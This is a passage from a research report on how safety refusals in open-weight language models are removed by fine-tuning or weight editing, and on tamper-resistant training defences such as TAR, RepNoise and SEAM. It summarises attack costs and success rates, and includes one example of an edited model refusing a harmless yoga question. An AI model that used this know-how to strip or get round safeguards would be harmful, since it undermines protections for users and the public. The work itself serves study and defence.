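Criminals also sell access to uncensored models. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that in August the security company Sophos found a subscription on offer for between about $22 and $75 a month. The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was probably a version of Qwen. When the researchers asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, the cheapest tier supplied code and an explanation. They did not run the code, so the test shows that the service will answer such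 a request, but not whether the code works.

### Who uses these models

The best public evidence of how people use altered models comes from the software they build on them. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 such projects on GitHub. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Ninety-two projects were for sexual roleplay or stories, and nine were dedicated to generating malware.

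The researchers classed 411 of the 1,643 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. They classed none as harmless, even among the programs for handling documents. They used a language model to sort the projects, and no person checked the results. Most of the projects also seem to have very few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or about seven each. The 25% figure is close to useless as a measure of how many people use altered models to do harm, but it does show that hundreds of people have publicly advertised that purpose.

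Models with refusals removed have legitimate uses. Security testers have to write attacks to check whether a client's defences stop them, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks can't help. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist plots. Novelists and roleplayers want characters who behave badly. The developer of the automated removal tool also objects, on political grounds, to a very small group of companies deciding what everyone else may ask.

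Whether the benefits of these models outweigh the risks is a matter of opinion at present. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the Transformer article, the tool's developer says that most demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies in the same report that the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research made it possible to remove refusals by editing a model's weights, would like a middle path in which people can customise models without removing nearly every safeguard. None of them has usage data, and such data may never exist because these models run on private machines.

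### Documented harm

For language models, the public evidence of harm consists mostly of anecdotes and demonstrations. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, and that someone on a crime forum recommended the automated removal tool to a user who wanted to make scam calls. Neither account establishes that an attack or a fraud followed. In April 2026, NCITE gave members of Congress a closed-door demonstration of altered models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) summarises NCITE's finding as extremists "increasingly turning" to these models, but gives no figures. The lawmakers evidently found the demonstration alarming, but a demonstration can only show what a model will say, not how many extremists have used one.

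The evidence of intent is much stronger for image tools, because it comes from users' actual requests rather than download counts. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics studied widely used image tools on Hugging Face and set up some of its own to see what people would request. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The group reports that 6.7% targeted a minor, and that only 3% of the tools it audited showed any sign of moderation. It chose the tools because they were popular, so the percentages don't describe image generation in general.

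Cases of harm from altered image models also provide little evidence about how durable refusals are, because image generators often have no trained refusal to remove. They are limited by what they can depict, and people extend that by training them on more pictures. The harm from these altered models is good evidence that some people will use whatever a public model can do, and that a host may do little to stop them. It doesn't show how much of the harm from language models is due to missing refusals, because a person with bad intentions might have coaxed the same answer out of an unaltered model or found it with a search engine.

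## Experiments on how easily ordinary safety training is undone

In controlled experiments, researchers can record the effort and failures that public uploads leave out, because they start with a known model and give it the same requests before and after changing it. Three papers reporting such experiments appeared in October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2.

Llama 2 was a good test case because Meta had worked hard on its refusals. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's own account, describes training the chat models on hostile requests paired with safe answers, then rewarding safe behaviour with a separate scoring model. Meta also had the models write answers while instructed to be safe and responsible, then trained them to answer that way without the instruction.

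### Three papers in one month

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5's weights were not public, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service. The researchers tested the models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

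| Training material | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful in them | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Harmless instructions, first collection | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Harmless instructions, second collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
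| Harmless questions about images | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because the tests ran the models under different standing instructions. The third row gives the highest rate from several lengths of training.)

Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on ten took only five updates to the weights. The damage extended well beyond the examples, since none of the 330 test requests had appeared in training. The ten examples in the third row got past every screening tool the researchers tried, so a company that sells fine-tuning cannot rely on such tools to catch abusers. When a model's weights are open, people can fine-tune it without anyone checking their data.

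In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples, using about an hour on one processor. The models then answered harmful requests in three categories that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, and they still handled ordinary requests well. All the training examples were single questions in English, but the change carried over to longer conversations and to French and Chinese. According to the researchers, the safety training that these 100 examples undid had used about 100,000 examples.

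In the third paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They used one processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of making the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. Its score on a general knowledge exam went from 62% to 63%, so it easily met the condition that a model should keep most of its ability.

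The original refusals were weaker than 744 out of 783 suggests, though. On another set of requests, a simple change of wording lowered the refusal rate of the unaltered Llama 2 models to between 35% and 55%, so users could already get many of those answers without changing the weights. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models refused none of the reworded requests.

Removal then became much faster. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports stripping the safety training from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in one minute and from the 70-billion version in 30 minutes, on a single processor. It estimates that the same job took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The change fits in a file under 100 megabytes, which others can add to their own copies of the model.

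### Erosion by accident

The last three rows of the table show what happens when a well-meaning customer trains a model on ordinary questions and helpful answers. These results are in some ways more surprising than those in the first three rows. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to refuse. In both models, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

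Mixing in examples of refusals helped only partly. When the researchers added 250 of them to the first harmless collection, GPT-3.5's rate of worst-rated answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did not lower it further, and the rate stayed about four times as high as before any fine-tuning.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After training on just 100 harmless examples, models that had given almost no unsafe answers gave them to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests. That figure is the worst result across several models and datasets, and the two papers used different models and training settings, so it is hard to say how large the problem is for a typical business. Qi and colleagues had already found that more aggressive training does more damage.

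Guo and colleagues compared the fine-tuning examples whose effect on the weights conflicts most with that of safety training, those that conflict least, and a random selection, and found that all three did similar damage. Leaving out the few most conflicting examples, which earlier researchers had blamed, is therefore unlikely to prevent the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that screening for toxic text doesn't help either, because harmless examples contain none. It is safer for a business to test the model's refusals again after every round of fine-tuning.

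### Why so little training is enough

Safety training is easy to undo partly because it mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tested this on base models, which have had no safety training. Making a Llama 2 base model start its answers with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, which is most of the reduction that full safety training achieves.

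The researchers also tracked how a Llama 2 chat model stopped refusing as they fine-tuned it on harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's first few tokens far more than the later ones. The weakness probably comes from the examples used in safety training, which almost never include an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. As a result, the model gets almost no training in stopping partway through a harmful answer.

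Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 models for weights that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks, and found that about 3% of the weights fit this description. Disabling them raised the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests from zero to more than 90%, with little loss of general ability.

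If so few weights matter, a developer might try to lock them. The researchers found that this protected the model only against slight fine-tuning. They suspect that more training creates new routes around the locked weights. In any case, the owner of a private copy would have no reason to keep them locked.

Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, a model's internal signal for refusing still grew stronger through the later layers, but a signal for complying rose earlier and ended up higher. This fits with how easily they could repair the damage. A few safety examples brought the refusals back, and starting the answer with a refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights. A business that notices it has accidentally weakened a model's refusals can therefore restore them easily, but this doesn't help against someone who wanted to remove them.

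*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* mentions another possible cause, an "elasticity" effect in which a model springs back towards its earlier behaviour because pre-training used much more data than safety training. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has shown how much each contributes.

### One direction or several

While a language model processes a request, its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that models often represent a concept, such as whether a text is cheerful, as a direction in that space.

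Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found that refusals largely depended on one direction in the model's internal activations. Suppressing it mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

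The researchers could make the suppression permanent by editing the weights. This required no examples of harmful answers, and the computing cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The effect depended partly on the model's standing instructions. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with Meta's default instructions, which tell the model to be safe, and to 79.9% without them. The higher figure is the relevant one for open weights, because anyone running a private copy can delete the instructions. Edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 75% and 84% of requests with or without default instructions.

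Later work has disputed the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. They also found cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions behind them were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. But strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Which direction was strengthened mainly affected the style of the refusal. Suppressing the safety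 direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unsuitable for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being incomplete or impossible.

Recognising harm and refusing to help also seem to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model still represented a request as harmful internally after an attack suppressed its refusal. Guo and colleagues found something similar after harmless fine-tuning, and Reblitz-Richardson found that an edited model could still distinguish right from wrong.

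A single direction is too simple a description of refusal, but targeting one is often enough to remove it, and refusal's durability depends on the easiest method that works. The dispute matters more to people designing defences, because training that protects one direction may leave others exposed.

### Larger models have more to expose

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap, the extra dangerous capability that removing refusals exposes, in five Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They compared each original model with versions altered by weight editing, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, and by fine-tuning on harmless examples. They tested the models with 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and with the exam on related knowledge.

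Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, though the 70-billion-parameter version complied more often. The altered models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed exam scores, which rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

These figures explain why the safety gap widens as models get larger. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests after alteration, their effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81, respectively. After correcting for lucky guesses, the largest model's exam score is about twice the smallest's.

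Among the original models, by contrast, the measure stayed roughly flat as size increased, because refusals hid most of the larger models' extra knowledge. A developer that tests only its finished models could therefore conclude that the largest is no more dangerous than the smallest. That would be roughly true of a hosted service, but not of weights that anyone can alter.

The researchers studied only two model families, neither of which was trained to resist tampering. Their measure may also score altered models too high, because a model that does well on harmless exam questions might do worse on dangerous requests.

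### Side effects

Removing refusals can also change other behaviour. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the Llama models harmless trivia questions, and the fine-tuned versions gave answers that another model rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse. The loss was smaller in larger models. Weight editing caused almost no such loss, which helps explain why hobbyists like it.

Weight editing also has side effects. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, scores on three ordinary exams changed by at most 1.5 points, but scores on a test of truthfulness always fell, by 1 to 3.5 points. Some loss is expected, because that test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a cautious reply is often right. Wollschläger and colleagues cut the loss by an average of 40% by choosing more carefully which direction to remove, so some of the damage comes from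 imprecise editing and could shrink as methods improve.

A better test for side effects would use a task unrelated to refusal. An experiment in July 2026 did this with 21,600 stock market decisions. Each week for 18 weeks, the original and edited versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model predicted whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. All the versions received the same instructions and none ever refused, so any difference between an original and its edited version had to be a side effect.

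The edited models were more optimistic, predicting a rise more often than the originals by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also justified their decisions at greater length and used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise themselves. Stated confidence fell in Gemma but rose in Qwen. Neither the original nor the edited versions showed any skill at picking shares, and the edited models' apparent advantage came from movements in the market as a whole.

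The result on optimism is the strongest because it was chosen in advance as the main outcome. The findings about length and doubt came from looking through the data afterwards. One person made both edited models, so another editor's versions might behave differently. Still, a general knowledge exam would not have revealed a change like this. A business that uses an "uncensored" model to make decisions may get different decisions even on questions the original would have answered.

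### What the experiments can't settle

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer model releases and found that the newer models were not uniformly harder to alter.

Most of the experiments used small models. Qi, Yang, Wei and their colleagues tested open models with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The removals from DeepSeek's much larger R1 show that size alone doesn't protect a model, although larger models take more computing power to modify. With eight data-centre processors, Dombrowski and colleagues could fine-tune a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama but could not apply their weight-editing method to it.

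Automatic scoring is another weakness of these experiments. Many count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which fails when a model apologises and then answers anyway. Yang and colleagues saw this and checked the remaining answers by hand. Young cites a comparison with human ratings in which phrase-matching scored 0.37 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A widely used automatic classifier scored 0.61, and language models trained for the job scored about 0.81. Errors of this size matter a great deal when two methods or models differ by a few points, but hardly at all when refusals fall from 95% to 1%.

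The most serious gap is between answering a harmful request and giving help that works. In one experiment that Young describes, removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on a computer security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Hossain and colleagues require a model to keep its general ability, which rules out models that have become useless but doesn't show that a particular answer about a weapon is correct. Checking that would take a test made up of realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and note that publishing one could be a security risk.

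## Training methods meant to resist tampering, and the theory of their limits

More refusal training doesn't make refusals more durable. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, gave a Llama 2 chat model 10,000 further examples of refusals and then fine-tuned it on harmful material. In all six versions of this attack, the model ended up at least as harmful as one without the extra training.

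Tamper-resistant training prepares a model's weights before release to resist harmful fine-tuning or editing. Nobody can intervene after the weights are downloaded, so the preparation has to work by itself. Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for success. The protected model should withstand as many steps of harmful training as possible, keep its ordinary abilities, hold up against harmful examples the developer never used, and learn harmless tasks as easily as before. Resistance alone would be easy to achieve, because overwriting the weights with random numbers removes every harmful ability along with all the others.

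Most of these methods interfere with the mechanics of fine-tuning. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the examples it should imitate. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. An attacker does the same with a loss measured on harmful examples. The developer tries to release weights that make the attacker's loss hard to lower.

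### Training against simulated attacks

The most direct way to prepare for an attack is to rehearse it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. This safeguard doesn't need to resist tampering.
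2. The developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At several points in this simulated attack, the developer measures how harmful the copy has become, using examples that the attack did not train on.
4. The developer works out which change to the original weights would have left the attacked copy less harmful, and which change would best preserve ordinary ability. The original weights then move slightly in the combined direction.
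5. The developer discards the copy and starts again from step 2, for 750 rounds when protecting against hazardous knowledge and 100 when protecting refusals.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a × E[H(attack(θ))] + b × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and H measures how harmful the model is with those weights. E is the average over the kinds of attack in the rehearsal. R measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost, and a and b are fixed numbers that set how much each term counts. R combines the model's usual prediction error on harmless text with the distance between its internal activity on that text and its activity before the rehearsals began.

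Step 4 uses an approximation, because an exact calculation would require tracing how each original weight affected all 64 steps of the attack, which takes far too much computing for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it calculates the gradient of H at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Even with this shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues needed eight data-centre processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, and they list scaling to larger models as an unsolved problem.

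The choice of H mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's loss, but the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of the attack, after which it fell quickly and stayed low. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead rewards the model for spreading its predictions as evenly as possible over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary after a simulated attack. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, H is low when the attacked model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

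### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with a multiple-choice exam in weapons-related biology, chemistry and computer security, where guessing would score about 25%. The "best alternative" column below shows the lowest average score after attack among the four other methods compared.

| Subject | No protection | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Best alternative after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
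|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These averages are far better than those of the alternatives, but TAR also lowered the general knowledge score by between 11% and 19% of its starting value. That is more damage than Hossain and colleagues allow in a successful attack, for which their limit is a tenth. The developer can adjust the balance between resistance to attack and general ability. When the researchers lowered a from 4 to 1, the biology model still scored 62.5% on general knowledge, but attacks then brought its biology score back to an average of 39.9%.

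An average over attacks is also the wrong measure of durability, because an attacker needs only one that works. Of the 26 attacks on the biology model, 18 left its score within five percentage points of chance. Six brought the score back above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, almost the score of the unprotected model. The two most successful attacks used a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. TAR's training had not included that form. By the least-effort definition of durability, the biology safeguard was about as weak as no safeguard, even in its developers' own tests.

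The researchers reply that a developer can patch such gaps by adding the missing attack to the rehearsal. They had already done this once, after an early version of TAR failed against attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous training. Those attacks brought the biology score back to 58.7%. After the researchers added a similar attack to the rehearsal, the score was 29.7%. Longer rehearsals also gave longer protection, and rehearsals of 64 steps protected against many attacks of 500 steps. Patching works against attacks the developer has thought of, but the attacker moves second and can look for one the developer left out.

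TAR did much less for refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any tampering, the protected model answered 31.4% of requests written to get past refusals, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score was also lower, at 6.3 out of 10 rather than 8.1. A developer who used TAR this way would give every user a worse model with weaker refusals, in return for a reduction of about nine percentage points in the harmful requests it answers after tampering.

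The hazardous-knowledge version passed a test of harmless fine-tuning. After training on economics, the biology model's economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the weapons-related exam rose by only 2 points. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that when TAR blocked an attack, the model's general ability usually collapsed too. A biology company whose training data included some restricted material could therefore ruin its copy of the model without meaning any harm.

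### From "thousands" of steps to "hundreds"

The claims for TAR became weaker between the first version of the paper and the published one. The abstract of the 2024 preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) says that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2025 says "hundreds". The preprint reports up to 28 test attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. The published paper reports 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, with a default length of 500 steps. The preprint also concludes that tamper resistance is a "tractable problem", while the published abstract says only that progress is possible.

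An appendix to the published paper explains most of the change. Outside researchers had found that TAR's results after 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a fault in a software library, which had replaced their chosen random orders with a default, so the test attacks used orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks during training. Once they fixed the fault, protection held for 500 steps regardless of the order, and after that it varied. They also found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve ordinary ability. It had left the first models vulnerable to carefully worded prompts, so they cleaned the data and trained new models.

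The researchers acted in good faith and documented the errors openly, but the case shows how easily a developer can overestimate a defence. The faulty test gave good results because it resembled the training. Even the corrected figure is modest in practice, since Casper and colleagues estimate that much longer attacks would cost little.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to scramble the patterns of internal activity (representations) that appear when a model reads harmful text. Rosati and colleagues aimed it at the harmful abilities that survive refusal training, which show up in these patterns. The method doesn't simulate attacks during training.

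It trains the model on a loss with three parts:

ordinary loss + α × noise loss − β × harmful loss

The ordinary loss keeps the model good at harmless text. The harmful loss has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The noise loss measures how much the model's internal activity on harmful text differs from random noise, so training makes that activity more like noise. The numbers α and β set how much the three losses count relative to each other.

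The middle part is there because a model can lose the ability to write harmful answers while its internal activity still contains everything needed to produce them. An attacker would then have to repair only the last stage. No later stage of a system can contain more information about the input than the stage before it, a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If the activity were pure noise, the later layers could recover nothing about the input from it. This holds for the network at release, but fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so an attacker can in principle teach them the lost distinctions again. RepNoise makes that relearning slower but can't rule it out.

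In the developers' tests, a separate classifier gave each model a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The Llama 2 model started at 0.05. Attacks with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples raised the score of an unprotected copy to between 0.47 and 0.74, but the protected model's score never rose above 0.13. The protected model also stayed within 2 points of the original on ordinary exams and learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as an unprotected one. The defence also worked against types of harm left out of its training. For example, when the researchers left out crime and then attacked with examples about crime, the score reached only 0.13.

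RepNoise's protection depended on changes to the network's early layers. When the researchers kept it from altering the first layers, it gave no protection (0.73 after an attack with 1,000 examples). Preventing changes to the last dozen layers made almost no difference. A version without the noise part changed mainly the last layers and failed against strong attacks. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary safety training is shallow, though the work on opening words measured depth by position in the answer rather than by layer.

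The same paper reports that more data or more aggressive training could still defeat RepNoise, and that the result was sensitive to how the developer set up the defence. The biggest weakness is that RepNoise succeeded only in tests where the attack and the defence used harmful questions from the same large collection. A different collection broke the protection. An attacker has no reason to use the defender's collection, so the successful tests covered a case that favours the defence.

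### Models that break when misused

TAR sometimes ruined a model's general ability when an attacker fine-tuned it aggressively enough. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) makes this damage the purpose of the training. Its method, SEAM, links harmful and ordinary tasks so that improving the model at one makes it worse at the other.

The link is a matter of direction. A gradient is a list of numbers with one entry for each weight, so it has a length and a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two gradients says how far they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For a small step that lowers the harmful loss, the effect on the ordinary loss is approximately:

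change in ordinary loss = −(step size) × (length of harmful gradient) × (length of ordinary gradient) × cosine

Suppose the step size is 0.01, the harmful gradient has length 2, the ordinary gradient has length 3 and the cosine between them is −0.8. The attacker's step then changes the ordinary loss by −0.01 × 2 × 3 × (−0.8), a rise of 0.048. The same step lowers the attacker's own loss by about 0.01 × 2 × 2, or 0.04, so the ordinary loss rises slightly more than the attacker's loss falls. If the cosine were 0, the attacker would make the same progress without raising the ordinary loss.

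SEAM's training pushes this cosine towards −1. It also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and makes it worse at predicting harmful answers. Because the model starts out worse, an attacker needs more steps, and each one does more damage. Calculating exactly how every weight affects the cosine would again take too much computation, so the method estimates it by comparing gradients at two slightly different sets of weights.

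Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model this way on seven of 14 types of harm, then attacked it with examples of the other seven. Ability here means the average score on four ordinary tests.

| Strength of attack | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
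| Middle | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The model collapsed under strong attacks, as intended. It scored zero because its answers had become useless, not because it refused. When the researchers removed the part of the training that opposes the gradients, the model kept its abilities after the attacks, so this part causes the collapse.

The SEAM researchers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main series achieved this, but the weakest attack, in the first row of their table, narrowly did. A weak attack may therefore work better against a model that loses its abilities under a strong one. In another test, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest harmless. The SEAM model's harmfulness reached 9.5%, with its ability hardly changed, compared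 with 76.6% for an ordinary model, so SEAM still gave substantial protection.

Fine-tuning the protected model on harmless tasks mostly worked. It learned to sort news articles and judge the tone of reviews about as well as the original, and lost 1.5 points on school mathematics. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original (16% versus 24%).

The threat of collapse may not deter attackers much. Wang and colleagues found a collapsed model extremely hard to restore, but an attacker who still has the original download can start again, having lost only one training run. The attacker can also watch the ordinary loss during training and look for a way to lower the harmful loss without raising it. Such a route may exist because a cosine measured on the developer's examples is weak evidence about other sets of examples. The researchers tried some attacks of this kind without success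 and left stronger ones to future work. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), attacks that preserve the model's abilities have since broken both SEAM and TAR.

### Protecting refusals from weight editing

Weight editing needs a different defence because it involves no further training for a defender to obstruct. Defenders have tried to make the refusal direction hard to find, or to make the model refuse even when that direction is removed.

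In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that refusals were the weak point because most are short and nearly identical, which leaves one concentrated signal. To spread that signal through the whole answer and across many directions, they trained three small models on 4,289 longer refusals mixed with 5,711 ordinary examples. Each long refusal gives a neutral account of the subject, declines, and then gives a moral reason.

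After weight editing, the three ordinary models refused between 14% and 21% of harmful requests, while the specially trained models still refused 91% to 97%. The training lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by about one point. Editing also damaged the specially trained models more than the ordinary ones. The specially trained Llama 2 model lost a further 4.6 points on the exam, and about a tenth of its answers stopped making sense. This suggests that its refusal signal had become linked to things the model needs for other work.

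The result is impressive for such a simple change, but the scoring may overstate how many refusals survived. Another language model sorted the answers into safe and unsafe, and it might have counted an answer as safe when the edited model gave the neutral account but never refused. More importantly, the experiment tested only weight editing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, harmless fine-tuning badly weakened even refusals that gave reasons. The models and the wording of the refusals differed, but an attacker who finds editing difficult can presumably fine-tune instead.

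*Fool's Gold* describes several defences that build weight editing into training. DeepRefusal repeatedly removes the refusal direction while the model is learning to refuse, so the model has to rebuild the behaviour by other means. ART trains against a simulated edit at whichever layer would do the most harm. In ART's own evaluation, variants of the edit still had an escape rate of 0.49 to 0.68. A third defence plants a decoy signal, which is meant to draw edits away from the real refusal mechanism. An attacker who accounted for the decoy raised the attack success rate back to 0.65.

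*Fool's Gold* assumes that someone editing the weights will succeed in removing refusal. It leaves refusal alone and changes what the model writes once refusal is gone. The method tries to make removal unrewarding rather than prevent it, much as SEAM does for fine-tuning.

These defences are hard to compare because each paper chose its own attacks. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes making the refusal direction inseparable so that an editor can't cut it out, also lists the attacks each earlier defence faced in its original paper. A high score against one simple edit is much weaker evidence than a moderate score against an attacker who has studied the defence.

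### Slowing down an attacker's training

All these methods were tested in experiments but had little theory behind them. Without a theory, a developer can't tell whether a defence stopped an attack because attacks of that kind are hard or because the attacker chose the wrong settings. One promising theory focuses on how quickly an attacker can retrain the model. If the developer can shape the attacker's loss so that training takes an enormous number of steps, the attacker may run out of time or money.

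With only two weights, the loss can look like a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the lowest point. The curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes, is high across the valley and low along it. A step that is too long for the steep direction lands higher up the opposite side, and repeated steps of that size move the weights further and further from the floor. The steep direction therefore limits the step size, and steps within that limit make very little progress along the floor.

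For a simple bowl-shaped loss (a quadratic), the arithmetic is exact. Let κ be the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest, and set the step size to suit the steepest direction. After t steps, the remaining error along the valley floor is this fraction of the original:

(1 − 1/κ)^t

With κ = 10, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and it takes about 44 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold. With κ = 1,000, each step removes only a thousandth, and the same reduction takes about 4,600 steps. The attacker therefore needs about a hundred times as many steps to cover the same distance.

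Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, asked whether a developer could slow an attacker's training of a real language model, and considered three ways to do it. The first is to put the released weights in a dip from which training can't escape, but such dips are rare in large networks, and finding one takes an impractical amount of computing. The second is to move the weights far from any harmful setting, which is difficult because a pre-trained model already lies close to weights that suit most tasks. The third is to increase the curvature.

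The paper's first theorem connects the curvature of the loss to the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix, which a developer can control. Each layer multiplies its input by this matrix, a table of weights, and the largest singular value is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The theorem says that the highest curvature is at least as large as this value multiplied by factors that depend on the neighbouring layers and on how well the layers line up. So a developer can increase the curvature by increasing one layer's largest singular value, as long as the other factors aren't close to zero. If the layers line up badly, the guaranteed minimum is small, and the developer has to alter more layers.

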